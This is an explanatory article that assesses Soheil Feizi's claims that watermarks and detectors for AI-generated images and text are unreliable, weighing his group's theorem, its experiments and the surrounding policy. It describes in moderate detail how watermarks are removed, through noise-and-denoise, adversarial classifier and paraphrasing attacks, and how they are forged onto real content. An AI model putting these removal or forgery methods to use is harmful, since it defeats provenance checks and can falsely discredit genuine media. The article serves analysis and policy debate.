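# Soheil Feizi's public statements on AI watermarks and AI detectors

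## What Feizi told the press in 2023 about image watermarks

Soheil Feizi is an associate professor of computer science at the University of Maryland, where his research group studies how AI systems fail, including under deliberate attack. In October 2023, after the group had published attacks on a range of image watermarks, he told several news outlets that no reliable watermark for AI images existed, and that one broad class of watermarks would never be reliable. These watermarks are signals that AI companies build into the images their systems make so that software can recognise them later. Feizi has also argued that software for spotting AI-written text is not fit for judging students.

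Both arguments concern the same practical problem. AI systems produce pictures and prose that pass for human work, and editors, teachers and voters often need to know whether a person or an AI made them.

Feizi received his doctorate from MIT in 2016 and joined the University of Maryland in 2018, according to *Soheil Feizi*, a conference speaker profile from AI Engineer. His university home page, *Reliable & Trustworthy AI*, lists the limits of AI detection and watermarking among his research subjects and mentions his 2024 testimony to a US House task force on AI. In January 2025 he won a US government award for early-career scientists. The university's *UMD Computer Scientist Soheil Feizi Receives Presidential Early Career Award* describes the mission of his company, RELAI, as making AI reliability accessible. He founded RELAI in 2024, after the statements discussed here, and his home page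 now describes it as a startup working on continual learning for AI agents. Neither description mentions selling watermarks or detectors.

### Watermarks, detectors and their errors

A watermark needs a generator that plants a signal and a matching detector that looks for it. Scientific American's *Tech Companies’ New Favorite Solution for the AI Content Crisis Isn’t Enough*, from August 2023, gives a simple example in which the generator shifts the colour of small clusters of pixels to form a kind of barcode that a machine can read and most people cannot see. Google's SynthID, released in a test version that same month, also marks an image's pixels invisibly. Srinivasan (2024), in *Detecting AI fingerprints*, points out that a developer can build a detector only for its own watermark, because the detector must be designed to look for a specific signal. Google's detector therefore cannot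 identify images from generators that don't plant Google's signal.

An AI detector examines only the finished work, with no planted signal to look for. For example, a program might check a portrait for the small flaws that image generators tend to leave behind. Provenance metadata is a signed record, attached to a file, of where the file came from and how people have edited it. A phone camera might, for instance, attach a certificate of origin to every photograph. The main standard for such records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Adobe and Microsoft.

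These systems can make two kinds of error. A false positive is human work that the software flags as AI-made, such as a news photographer's real picture. Evasion causes the opposite error. For example, someone generates a fake photograph of a politician and removes the watermark, so the detector passes it as unmarked. Spoofing is deliberately causing a false positive, such as by adding a company's watermark to a real and perhaps obscene photograph so that the detector attributes it to that company's generator.

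Researchers often measure a detector's performance by its AUROC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen watermarked image higher than a randomly chosen unmarked one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. A detector with an AUROC of 0.65 ranks 65 of 100 such pairs correctly, which is little use to anyone deciding whether a particular photograph is real. An AUROC far below 0.5 means that an attacker has made watermarked images look less watermarked than ordinary ones.

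His group's 2023 paper, *Robustness of AI-Image Detectors*, by Saberi, Sadasivan and colleagues, makes a distinction that matters for everything Feizi said. It separates low-perturbation watermarks, which change an image very little, from high-perturbation watermarks, which change it more. The paper measures this change statistically, by how far the whole population of marked images lies from the population of unmarked ones. News reports often called the two types "invisible" and "visible", which is misleading because a viewer may notice nothing at all in a high-perturbation image. The paper's leading example of a high-perturbation watermark is Tree-Ring, a method by Yuxin Wen, John Kirchenbauer, Jonas Geiping and Tom Goldstein, who described it as "invisible" in the title of their own 2023 paper.

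### The interviews

Wired published Feizi's best-known statements on 3 October 2023. "We don't have any reliable watermarking at this point," he told the magazine. He said of low-perturbation marks, "There's no hope." He also doubted that watermarking was a good use of resources for a company like Google. According to the University of Maryland's *Researchers Say Current AI Watermarks Are Trivial to Remove*, an excerpt from another outlet's report on the Wired interview, the researchers found it even easier to add fake marks to real images than to evade the marks on AI images.

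In an email to The Register, a technology news site, Feizi wrote that the approach of "Google and other tech giants" to watermarking as a defence against deepfakes "is not going to work". Inquirer Technology's *Study says watermarking AI images doesn't work* (2023), which relayed the exchange, also reported that the researchers had not analysed Google's or OpenAI's mechanisms. They based the prediction on their results with other methods, saying that their attacks could "break every existing watermark that we have encountered".

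Feizi's statements grew more absolute over the month. He told The Verge, a technology news site, that the problem "is theoretically impossible to be solved reliably", as quoted in the University of Maryland's *Watermarks Aren’t the Silver Bullet for AI Misinformation*. In Tech Brew's *Is trying to watermark AI images a losing battle?*, published on 11 October, he said that his group had shown "theoretically" that low-perturbation techniques would never become reliable, and that "reliable methods won't be possible even in the future". He also rejected the common fallback position that an unreliable watermark is still informative, saying "it actually provides zero information".

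Feizi told Tech Brew that he did not believe anyone would be able to tell a real image from an AI-generated one just by looking at it, and that the problem was getting harder as generators improved. He proposed educating people to be sceptical of text, images and video.

### Three different claims

In these remarks, Feizi makes one claim about the state of the art in 2023 and another about what is possible in principle, and he also advises companies. The three are easy to confuse, but they need quite different evidence.

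Feizi's statement that "we don't have any reliable watermarking at this point" was about the state of watermarking at the time, so experiments could support it. His group had run experiments on methods from the research literature. Applying those results to the commercial systems he named in his email was reasonable, since the attacks did not depend on one particular design, but in October 2023 it was unproven that they would carry over. Later work partly supports his claim. The University of Waterloo's *Watermarks offer no defense against deepfakes* reported in July 2025 that a newer attack, tested on watermarks including SynthID, succeeded more than half the time across different AI models. A watermark that can be removed that often is hardly secure, but the result falls short of the total failure that Feizi's words suggested.

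Feizi was more pessimistic in all of these interviews than in his paper about whether a robust watermark is possible. The paper's theorem concerns low-perturbation watermarks under a particular kind of attack. The paper calls the theorem's guarantee "vacuous" for high-perturbation watermarks, so the group had to defeat those by experiment. Breaking two existing high-perturbation designs does not prove that every such design will fail. Saberi and colleagues therefore concluded that designing a robust watermark is "a challenging, but not necessarily impossible task". They wrote that such a watermark should change the image substantially, should not be something that a simple classifier can learn to recognise, and should withstand noise that an attacker carries over from other watermarked images.

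The theorem supports "There's no hope" and the "never" in Tech Brew, at least in substance, because both referred to low-perturbation marks. Feizi's remark to The Verge, as published, had no such restriction. It called the whole problem theoretically impossible, which goes further than anything he and his co-authors had proved.

Press reports disagreed about which class Google's SynthID belonged to. Tech Brew reported that Feizi and his co-authors counted systems like SynthID as low-perturbation, which would put it in the hopeless class. The Verge called SynthID "high perturbation", which would put it in the class that the paper left open. Feizi's group had not analysed SynthID, so readers had no measurement to show which report was right.

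Taken literally, the "zero information" remark is true only if a detector flags real images exactly as often as AI images. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 500 real images and 500 AI images are circulating. All the AI images started with a watermark, but attackers have stripped it from 50 of them. The detector flags the other 450, along with 5 real images by mistake. A flagged image is then AI-made about 99 times in 100, so a flag is very informative. An unflagged image still has a 9 per cent chance of being AI-made, so a clean result is much weaker evidence than a flag.

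Now suppose that forgers have also added the watermark to 450 of the 500 real images. The detector flags 450 real images and 450 AI-generated ones, so a flag doesn't help tell them apart. Feizi's remark describes this second case. His group had shown that forgery was feasible, so the case is possible. How closely the internet resembles it depends on how many people forge watermarks, which laboratory attacks can't measure.

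His advice to companies follows even less directly from the mathematics. Whether Google should spend money on watermarking depends on what it costs, what else the money could buy, and how much harm comes from careless fakes rather than skilled ones. Someone could accept every result in the paper and still think a cheap, unreliable watermark is worth having. The advice was relevant to policy at the time, since leading AI companies had promised the White House in July 2023 to develop ways of marking AI content.

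### The replies

That was more or less the position of the researchers who responded to Feizi in Wired. Hany Farid, a digital forensics specialist at the University of California, Berkeley, called robust watermarking part of the solution. He had held this view for months. In a March essay, *Watermarking ChatGPT, DALL-E and other generative AIs could help protect against fraud*, Farid (2023) argued that watermarks combined with signed records of origin would not prevent all abuse but would provide "some measure of protection". He expected a long contest like the one against spam and malware, with defenders adapting as attackers did. In August he told Scientific American that watermarking was "a mitigation strategy" and compared it to locking a front door, which people do even though a burglar can break the door down.

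Goldstein, Feizi's colleague at Maryland, described watermarking as harm reduction that would catch low-effort fakes even if skilled attackers got past it. Wen said that how serious the setback was depended on what people had hoped watermarking would do. Both had a personal stake because they had co-authored Tree-Ring, the method whose AUROC Feizi's group had reduced to 0.14. In the replies Wired reported, Goldstein and Wen didn't rely on the attack having failed, but disagreed with Feizi about what followed from it.

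Others in the debate had interests too. Two of the watermarking critics whom Wired quoted sell detection or evasion services, and stand to gain if customers give up on watermarks. On the other side, Farid wrote *Passive versus active photo forensics in the age of AI* for the Content Authenticity Initiative, a group that promotes provenance records, and his author note there says that he has joined it. These interests don't make anyone wrong, but Feizi published his evidence in a paper that others can check, and a vendor's verdict on a rival technology is worth less without similar evidence.

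### How reliable is reliable?

Much of the disagreement is over this word, which cryptographers define strictly. The Kempner Institute's *Watermarking in the Sand* defines a "strong" watermark as one that survives every attack by an opponent with limited computing power. The opponent can query the watermarked system and see its output, but has no inside access to another model of similar ability. An attack succeeds if it produces something just as good without the mark. A watermark fails this definition if even one method of attack succeeds, however few people ever use it.

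Feizi had few real opponents in 2023 on whether watermarks were foolproof. Every expert Scientific American interviewed that summer said that watermarking alone was not enough, and the magazine concluded that an infallible system seemed impossible. Google conceded that its own watermarking tool, SynthID, "isn't foolproof against extreme image manipulations".

Srinivasan, then a postdoctoral fellow at Harvard, applied a more modest standard in a guide for the Brookings Institution. He found watermarks accurate and harder to erase or forge than other ways of identifying AI content, while accepting that a motivated person could degrade them. Goldstein's harm reduction argument relies on the same standard. By this standard, a watermark's value depends on how many fakes it catches in ordinary use. Feizi's attacks only partly address that, because they show what a capable attacker can do but not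 how many people who post AI images are capable attackers or would go to the trouble.

A few months later, in early 2024, Feizi sounded more practical. He told the Washington Examiner that watermarks "can be quite vulnerable and unreliable in practice", according to TRAILS's *Don’t Count on Watermarking to Prevent Artificial Intelligence Deepfake Election Chaos*. This claim is much easier to defend than "theoretically impossible".

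Feizi's argument about spoofing is not easily reconciled with the modest standard. Farid's comparison with a door lock works well for evasion, because a householder whose lock is defeated is about as badly off as one with no lock. But a forged watermark can leave people worse off than no watermark at all. It can discredit a genuine photograph or link an obscene image to an uninvolved company, with the apparent authority of a technical test, and forgers have more to gain from this when the public trusts watermarks more.

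## The theorem and laboratory attacks behind his image claims

The theorem in the 2023 paper by Feizi's group concerns attacks that add random noise to an image, partly hiding the watermark, and then use software to remove the noise. Saberi and colleagues proved that if a watermark changes images only slightly, no detector can do well on images treated this way.

### What the theorem proves

The theorem adds the share of marked images that the detector misses to the share of unmarked images that it wrongly flags. The paper calls the second share the spoofing error, even when nobody has tried to fool the detector. A detector that labels every image unmarked misses all the marked ones and wrongly flags none, so its errors add up to 1, as they do for a coin flip. A total near 1 therefore means the detector is useless, and a total of 0 means it is perfect.

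For any detector, once the attacker has treated the images:

evasion error + spoofing error ≥ 1 − erf(r / (2√2))

Here r is the Wasserstein distance, W, between the marked and unmarked images, divided by the effective noise. W is the smallest average difference that can be achieved by pairing every unmarked image with a marked one. In the paper's notation, r = W√ᾱ / √(1 − ᾱ), where ᾱ falls from 1 towards 0 as the attacker adds more noise. The error function, erf(r / (2√2)), gives the share of the area under a bell curve that lies within r/2 standard deviations of its middle.

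If r is 1, the relevant share of the bell curve is the 38 per cent or so that lies within half a standard deviation of the middle, so the two errors must add up to at least 0.62. A detector that wrongly flags 1 per cent of unmarked images would then miss at least 61 per cent of marked ones. If r is 4, the share is about 95 per cent, and the errors need only add up to about 0.05. With the same 1 per cent of wrong flags, the theorem would allow a detector to catch up to about 96 per cent of marked images.

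The proof relies on the fact that adding random noise to two similar images can produce mostly the same set of noisy images. Nobody can say for certain which original an image in that shared set came from. Averaging over the matched pairs gives a limit on how well a detector can tell the two populations apart. Removing the noise afterwards doesn't help the detector, because denoising software works only from the noisy image and can't recover information that the noise destroyed. Xuandong Zhao and colleagues proved a similar result at about the same time.

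The theorem sets a real but narrow limit. It applies only to altered images, so a detector could work perfectly on images straight from the generator without contradicting it. The formula also counts false positives only among unmarked images that have gone through the attack. A news photographer's picture normally hasn't, and the theorem sets no minimum error for a detector that has to separate attacked fakes from untouched photographs.

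The formula also leaves out picture quality. It would hold even if the denoising software returned a grey smear, so only experiments can show whether the attacker gets a usable picture. Better software lets an attacker add more noise, which makes r smaller, and still recover a good picture. Denoising software will probably keep improving, so this gives some support to Feizi's prediction that low-perturbation watermarks will never become reliable.

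His "zero information" remark holds only when r is close to 0, where the minimum total error approaches 1. Even at r = 1, the theorem doesn't rule out a detector that flags 39 per cent of marked images and 1 per cent of unmarked ones, and a flag from that detector would be strong evidence of a watermark. For high-perturbation watermarks, r is so large that the minimum total error is almost 0, which is why the paper calls the bound vacuous for them.

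### What the experiments found

The group tested seven watermarks from the research literature on 100 images from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures. SynthID was not among the seven. The table shows how well the detectors worked after the noise attack, at the middle of the three reported strengths.

| Watermark | Average distance between marked and unmarked versions | AUROC after the noise attack |
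|---|---|---|
| DwtDct | 5.59 | 0.54 |
| DwtDctSvd | 5.54 | 0.56 |
| MBRS | not listed | 0.61 |
| RivaGAN | 4.19 | 0.62 |
| WatermarkDM | 7.26 | 0.64 |
| StegaStamp | 17.40 | 0.97 |
| Tree-Ring | 117.58 | 0.98 |

The attack barely affected StegaStamp and Tree-Ring, the two watermarks that the paper classes as high-perturbation. The other five all fell below 0.65, which is close to guessing, though WatermarkDM and MBRS still scored 0.88 and 0.91 at the mildest attack strength.

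The paper calls the changes to the pictures minimal, which slightly understates them. The attacked images with low-perturbation watermarks scored only 0.72 to 0.75 at the middle strength, on a common similarity scale where 1 means identical. The pictures were also small, at 256 pixels square.

These detectors failed far more often than the theorem requires. Because calculating the exact distance W takes a lot of computation, the group used the average distances in the table, which can only overestimate it. With those distances and a typical thousand-step noise schedule, r is roughly 6 or more even for RivaGAN, the faintest mark listed, and the error the theorem guarantees is below 0.01. Either the true distances are much smaller than the listed ones, or the detectors are much worse than the best possible. Either way, the evidence against these particular watermarks comes mainly from the experiments.

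The group used a different attack on the high-perturbation watermarks. They trained their own classifier to recognise a watermark from examples, then altered images until that classifier gave the wrong answer. The same alterations often fooled the real detector, which the attackers never queried. Very small changes brought Tree-Ring's AUROC to 0.14. StegaStamp withstood much larger changes, and its detector fell to chance level only under changes that the group says may leave visible traces.

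As a defence for Tree-Ring, the group ran attacked images through the noise-and-denoise treatment before checking them for the watermark. This raised the AUROC from 0.04 to 0.89 against one version of the attack, but a stronger version kept it at 0.07. The widely reported figure of 0.14 therefore describes a detector without countermeasures, though the stronger attack suggests that simple ones would not have protected it for long.

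The group also forged watermarks by transferring watermark signals onto real images, which made every detector they tried less accurate. RivaGAN was the most resistant, but its detector still mistook some forgeries for watermarked images, even at strict settings. This result does not rely on the theorem, and it concerns deliberate forgery rather than a detector's ordinary errors on noisy images.

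AUROC may also overstate how well the surviving watermarks held up. A company checking billions of images can tolerate very few wrong flags. In *SynthID-Image*, Google DeepMind's account of its own system, Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025) argue that AUROC is not sensitive enough at such low rates of wrong flags. They set their detectors to flag one unmarked image in a thousand. In the Maryland experiments, detection at low rates of wrong flags declined for all seven watermarks, including Tree-Ring, at some strength of the noise attack.

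Saberi and colleagues extended their reasoning to AI image detectors with a second theorem, which limits how accurate a detector can be if small disturbances rarely change its answer. For example, if a detector keeps its answer 99 per cent of the time under noise as large as the distance between real and fake images, as the detector represents them, its AUROC can't exceed about 0.83. The limit tightens as generators improve and that distance shrinks, which fits Feizi's remark that the problem was getting harder. In tests on manipulated face videos, the group's detectors became less accurate when trained to withstand more noise.

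### "Visible" watermarks and the SynthID label

Tree-Ring's design explains how a high-perturbation mark can go unnoticed. This type of image generator starts from random noise and turns it into a picture, and Tree-Ring hides a pattern in that noise rather than adding a mark to the finished picture. Asked for a photo of a dog, the generator may produce a different dog from the one it would have produced without the pattern. The two pictures differ greatly pixel by pixel, but neither looks marked. The StegaStamp paper's title also includes the word "invisible."

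The example also shows a weakness in how the paper sorts watermarks. A large average distance between paired images doesn't prove that the marked and unmarked populations are far apart. In the same way, two albums that contain the same photographs in a different order can differ greatly when compared page by page. Tree-Ring's survival of the noise attack is better evidence for the paper's classification of it, because under the theorem it could not have survived if the two populations had been very close.

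The disagreement over SynthID seems to come partly from a loose use of the term "high perturbation". The Verge's article, as reposted by the University of Maryland, applied it to marks that are more persistent than those that are easily cropped. The article thus used the term for how hard a mark is to remove rather than how much it changes the image.

Google's description of SynthID makes Tech Brew's low-perturbation label more plausible. SynthID adds its mark after the image is generated, and its developers required the marked copy to stay close to the original. They aimed for their own team to do no better than guessing in side-by-side comparisons, picking out the marked copy about half the time. But StegaStamp also adds an invisible mark to finished images and is in the high-perturbation class, so Google's description doesn't settle the question.

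### A broader impossibility result

A month after Feizi's interviews, Hanlin Zhang, Ben Edelman, Boaz Barak and three colleagues announced an impossibility result that better fits his remark to The Verge. Their paper, *Watermarks in the Sand*, covers any watermark in principle, however much it changes the image, including the high-perturbation ones that the Maryland theorem leaves open.

It needs two assumptions, which the authors explain in a Kempner Institute post. The attacker must be able to judge whether an output is good, even if they couldn't have produced it themselves. The same request must also have many good outputs that can be reached from one another through small changes. The attacker keeps making small random changes and rejects any that lower the quality. After enough changes, the result is effectively a random choice from all the good outputs. Most of those must be unmarked,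 or the detector would constantly flag work that has no watermark.

In the long run, the detector flags the attacker's output no more often than it flags unmarked work, so the watermark carries "zero information" for these outputs. Feizi's own theorem gives this result only as r approaches 0.

The assumptions seem reasonable for most pictures. A person can judge a fake photograph without knowing how to make one, and thousands of different images could satisfy a request for a flooded street. The assumptions are weaker when only a few images would do, such as when a forger needs one exact scene. The attacker gets an equally good answer to the original request, but it may be a different picture.

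The theorem also doesn't give a practical time limit. The authors tested their attack only on text models, where it removed the watermarks with a mild loss of quality, and they called it a proof of concept that was neither perfect nor very efficient. They expected attackers' advantage to grow as AI models improve, because better models are better judges of quality. Weaker guarantees remain possible, such as surviving a limited amount of editing. The authors thought these could be useful where nobody is trying to cheat, for example in keeping AI-made material out of training data.

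### Tests of deployed watermarks since 2023

Google has not claimed that SynthID escapes these limits. Gowal and colleagues designed it to survive ordinary edits such as cropping, compression and filters. For deliberate attacks, they write that "achieving perfect security is impossible" and that training a watermark to withstand the worst case remains largely unsolved. They aimed to make important attacks difficult and resource-intensive.

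Outside researchers have since found attacks that work. The University of Waterloo's *Watermarks cannot defend against deepfakes* (2025) describes a method that its researchers believe can remove any AI image watermark. A United Nations University blog post says the method cut SynthID's detection rate from 100 per cent to about 21 per cent. The post is wrong to dismiss any detection rate below 50 per cent as no better than chance, because a flag is still good evidence if the detector almost never flags images wrongly. But missing about four fakes in five is a serious failure for a system meant to catch them.

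In *MarkNull*, Cao, Li and colleagues (2026) dispute that the Waterloo method works on every watermark. They say it fails against watermarks hidden in a generator's starting noise, such as Tree-Ring's. Their own attack removed SynthID from all 20 Google-generated images they tested, according to checks through Google's Gemini chatbot, and kept image quality high. An older removal method had failed. Twenty images is a small sample, but the result is hard to attribute to luck. If the detector could still catch more than about 14 per cent of treated images, it would miss all 20 less than 5 per cent of the time.

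Feizi's 2023 verdict therefore still holds for SynthID, if "reliable" means able to withstand a capable attacker. The removal tests have also borne out his prediction about Google's approach. Even so, SynthID still had a reputation for toughness in the summer of 2026, as the title of Ars Technica's *Google's SynthID watermark is hard to break* (2026) suggests.

That July, an AI-generated picture of the US senator Mitch McConnell in a hospital bed spread widely on social media. Fact-checkers at Snopes found a SynthID watermark in it, according to eWeek's *Google SynthID Helped Expose a Viral McConnell Deepfake* (2026). The watermark had survived screenshots and reposting across several platforms, as The Next Web's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake* reported. Whoever made the picture either didn't try to remove the watermark or failed to. Goldstein and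 Farid had expected watermarks to catch this sort of fake.

Gemini has also given unreliable answers about SynthID without any known attack. In January 2026, The Intercept (2026) asked it several times whether one doctored White House image carried SynthID and got contradictory answers. In July, Lead Stories (2026) found that Gemini kept repeating its result for the first file in a conversation when users uploaded new ones. Google said on 16 July that it had fixed the fault. A chatbot misreporting a result is a different problem from a weak watermark, but a journalist relying on the answer may be unable to tell which has occurred. These faults also call for some caution about the 20-image test, which used Gemini too. However, Gemini still found the mark after the older attack, which suggests that it was checking the images properly.

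Google opened its SynthID detector to everyone on 7 October 2026 (Romero, 2026, *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally*). Two weeks later, Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, reported that the tool had labelled five images shared by politicians as made or edited with AI, although the people who had posted them denied it. Their denials don't prove that the images were untouched, but Google updated the tool after the investigation. If the images were real, the politicians faced a false accusation backed by a technical test, which is the harm Feizi had warned forgers could cause, but without a forger's involvement.

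## Government and company promises to label AI content

In July 2023, before Feizi's group published its attacks on image watermarks, several leading AI developers made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. In the fifth, they agreed to give people ways to tell whether audio or visual content was AI-generated, "including robust provenance, watermarking, or both", according to the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023).

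Because the promise included the words "or both", a company could keep it by using provenance metadata alone. The promise did not cover text, and it applied only to models more powerful than the best models then available, which included OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2. It also applied only to systems introduced after a company had developed its marking method, and it set no deadline for developing one. The companies also agreed to provide tools for checking whether their own systems had made a particular picture or recording.

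The commitment did not define "robust". The attacks that Feizi's group published three months later seriously undermine the promise only if the companies meant watermarks that would survive deliberate removal as well as ordinary editing.

President Joe Biden followed by signing *Executive Order 14110* on 30 October 2023. It required the Commerce Department to report on ways of authenticating content, tracking its origins, and detecting or labelling AI-generated material. The department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives watermarking as one example of these techniques in *Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*. The administration also wanted federal agencies to authenticate their own communications. However, the order did not oblige companies or agencies to use any of these techniques, as MIT Technology Review pointed out in *The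 Inside Scoop on Watermarking and Content Authentication*.

### Feizi's response

Feizi made his "theoretically impossible" remark to The Verge on the day Biden signed the order. According to the article, which the University of Maryland later reposted in part, he also said that he did not believe watermarking would be "a practical solution" to AI disinformation and that there was no "one-size-fits-all solution".

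In the same article, Sam Gregory, the head of the human rights organisation Witness, called for a "suite of approaches" to authenticating content. He expected people to break these measures, sometimes by accident, but valued them as harm reduction. He also warned that provenance records that identify a work's author could endanger satirists living under authoritarian governments, a risk that Feizi's research does not address.

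"Theoretically impossible" is a weak objection to the order itself, because Biden had asked for standards and a survey of several techniques. That work could still show which techniques are effective and for what uses.

A few days later, Feizi gave MIT Technology Review a more specific warning. He asked readers to imagine a message written by adversaries but carrying "a hidden official White House watermark". He said that such a forgery could cause more problems than watermarks solve, and repeated that watermarks provide "basically zero information". This forgery would make a false statement look official, whereas the forged watermarks in his earlier examples make real photographs look fake.

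The warning applies to hidden watermarks, but the administration was planning to work with C2PA, whose provenance records use digital signatures. Forging a signature requires the signer's private key, and studying thousands of signed files does not reveal it. Fritz (2026), in *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Image and Video Content*, calls such forgery practically infeasible if signers manage their keys well. MIT Technology Review noted that Feizi had not studied how well content authentication works, so his findings could not show whether this part of the plan would work.

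Signed records have other weaknesses. Many websites strip metadata from uploaded files, so a genuine White House picture can lose its proof of origin. A signature also shows only who vouched for a record, and the record may be false. These weaknesses are less dangerous than the forgery Feizi described, because removing a signature from a real statement does not make a fake one pass as official.

In early 2024, Meta announced that it would label AI-generated images on its platforms, partly by detecting watermarks built into the images. Feizi told the Washington Examiner that "adversarial actors" such as China or Iran could easily strip the watermarks from AI images and videos, or add them to real images.

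Hostile states may not need such attacks. Anyone who can edit the code that runs an AI model can usually switch off its watermark, according to NIST's *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024). A government with its own copy of an image generator could therefore produce unmarked fakes. This strengthens Feizi's case that labels like Meta's will not stop determined propagandists, though it has little bearing on whether the labels catch ordinary users of commercial image generators.

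Feizi also encouraged social media platforms to link to the source of an image so that users could judge whether it came from a malicious actor, according to TRAILS's copy of the article. Users could then consider who published a picture rather than how it was made. This would help with real photographs that have misleading captions, which no AI label can catch. But a platform would first have to find the original source, and people who spread fakes have good reason to hide it. The proposal also closely resembles the provenance records that he had not studied.

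Feizi was more welcoming in October 2024, when Google made its text version of SynthID open source. A text watermark slightly changes how often a language model chooses certain words, so that a detector with the right key can recognise the pattern. Google's researchers tested SynthID's on about 20 million chatbot responses and found no loss of quality in one of its modes, according to Nature Asia. Those results did not show how well the watermark would withstand attempts to remove it.

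Feizi called the open-source release a positive step. This is consistent with his earlier criticism, because outsiders can test a published method. But NIST warned that if everything needed to detect a watermark is public, attackers may find it easier to forge the watermark or to keep trying until an output escapes detection.

### From promises to legal duties

NIST published its final report on synthetic content in November 2024. President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order two months later. The law firm Paul Hastings' *White House Releases AI Action Plan* lists the revocation among the Trump administration's early steps against regulation, though the AI Action Plan also includes measures to combat synthetic media in the legal system. Biden's order had never required companies to watermark anything, so revoking it did not lift a watermarking requirement.

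Article 50(2) of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a form that machines can read and detect. Under Article 50(4), people and organisations that use AI to create deepfakes must disclose that the content is artificial. These duties apply from 2 August 2026, according to SCL's *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026). Unlike the 2023 commitments, they are legally binding and cover text.

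The marking methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible". That qualification matters for Feizi's argument because it means the law doesn't require perfection. A theorem showing that no watermark can be perfectly reliable therefore doesn't make the law impossible to obey. The qualification could even count against a provider that chose a fragile watermark when a tougher one was available. Puccetti (2026) points out in *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* that regulators still have to decide what "technically feasible" means in practice.

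The European Commission published a voluntary code of practice on 10 June 2026 to help companies comply. Independent experts wrote it, according to Munch (2026) in *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. The code calls for an imperceptible mark and sets a threshold for text at 200 tokens, according to PPC Land's *EU AI content rules force publishers to label*. Tokens are the words and word fragments that language models process, and 200 of them make roughly 150 English words. Feizi's theorem does not show that the code's call for an imperceptible mark must fail, because such a mark isn't necessarily a low-perturbation one.

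California's AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024, places similar duties on providers whose AI systems have more than a million monthly users. They must put a hidden disclosure in the images, video and audio their systems create, and offer the public a free detection tool. The disclosure must be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, again as far as technically feasible. The act does not require marks in text. In 2025, the state moved the act's starting date to 2 August 2026, the same day as the EU duties.

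Voluntary promises had produced uneven results before these laws applied. *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated Content* (2025) covers 50 widely used AI image systems. Only a minority of providers had adequate watermarking, according to another version of the study, *Adoption of Watermarking for Generative AI Systems in Practice* (2025). Feizi's attacks can't explain this shortfall, because attackers can only remove watermarks that providers have added.

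OpenAI announced new provenance measures in May 2026, and Anthropic introduced a text watermark that August, when the EU duties began to apply. A text watermark goes beyond what companies promised the White House in 2023.

### How text watermarks survive rewriting

Text is much harder to watermark than images, because it offers fewer places to hide a signal and small changes are easier to notice. Some answers have no room for a watermark. For example, the only sensible answer to "What is one plus one?" is the same whether a person or a chatbot writes it.

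Watermarks are easier to detect in longer passages. Puccetti tested six text watermarks on two fairly small language models, with the detectors set to flag 1 per cent of human-written texts by mistake. The detectors caught 96 to 100 per cent of marked passages of 200 tokens, and 83 to 96 per cent of those of 50 tokens. A hidden watermark in a short social media post, which Feizi gave as one of his examples in 2023, would therefore be less dependable than one in a full-length statement, even without an attack.

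Puccetti then replaced half the words in the passages with synonyms. The weakest result fell to 48 per cent, while the best watermark still scored about 90 per cent on one model and nearly 100 per cent on the other. He presents these figures as an illustration, not a full evaluation. Still, some designs survived far better than others, so it is too simple to say that text watermarks fail after rewriting.

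More thorough rewriting weakens detection further. NIST, citing an earlier paper by Feizi's group, reports that repeated rewriting can reduce detection to 20 per cent for passages of about 225 words. The text also loses some quality. In more practical settings, other researchers found that rewriting greatly weakened detection for short texts but only slightly for those longer than about 400 words. Longer texts give the detector more evidence.

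Puccetti reports that in 2025 Harel-Canada and colleagues systematically tested the attack by Zhang, Edelman, Barak and their colleagues, and found that text watermarks could resist it in practice. This does not refute Zhang and colleagues' impossibility theorem, but it suggests that the theorem's assumptions may not hold for much real text. The theorem is therefore weak evidence that the text watermarks companies now use are useless.

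Feizi's concern about forgery is better founded. A text watermark that survives heavy editing will also survive malicious editing. Someone could ask a company's chatbot for a harmless paragraph and change a few words to make it abusive, and the detector would still attribute the result to the company. Puccetti describes a dilemma in which the marks that are hardest to forge tend to be easy to remove. Digitally signed metadata, for example, is very hard to forge, but copying and pasting the text can remove it.

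Both NIST and Puccetti suggest using watermarks and signed metadata together, since one may survive if the other is lost. Puccetti accepts that this does not fully prevent forgery, because an attacker can discard the metadata and edit the watermarked text. A checker who treats text without a valid signature as unverified would avoid the worst mistake, which is accepting a forgery as genuine AI output, but would also have to distrust much genuine output that had lost its metadata.

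Puccetti also notes that some applications may need a far lower false positive rate than the 1 per cent in his tests, perhaps one in a million. A company can set its detector that strictly, but the detector will then miss more of the marked text, especially in short or edited passages.

### Feizi's influence on policy

Press coverage of Biden's order soon included Feizi's criticism. Fox Business' *President Biden's AI executive order has 'dangerous limitations'*, an article about the views of a deepfake detection company's chief executive, repeated his statement to Wired. It inaccurately described the forged watermarks as fake "logos or emblems", when the group had forged hidden signals. The article isn't evidence that any official acted on his statement.

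There is better evidence that official experts used his research. NIST's 2024 report cites the group's earlier paper on text, *Can AI-Generated Text Be Reliably Detected?*, and the 2023 image paper. It uses the image paper as a source on removing watermarks, including Tree-Ring, and on forgery, which it says reduced detectors' performance by around 5 to 20 per cent.

NIST described the theorem more carefully than Feizi had in his interviews. In its report, the agency said that the proof applies only to watermarks that keep an image close to an unmarked original, and that other designs may be more secure. It also left open how much the effort and computing power needed for an attack would deter malicious users. It recommended research into how often people try to remove or forge watermarks in practice, and how often they succeed.

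The European Commission procured three technical studies to inform its code of practice, according to its *Three studies on technical solutions to mark and detect AI-generated content* (2026). Fritz, who wrote the one on images and video, cites Feizi's image paper on watermark removal, forgery and Tree-Ring's weakness. He warns that a false sense of security could do more harm than good, and that people might add fake AI labels to discredit genuine content. Feizi has similar concerns, but Fritz draws a different conclusion. He recommends research into stronger watermarks, regular attempts by outsiders to break them, and legal penalties for malicious labelling.

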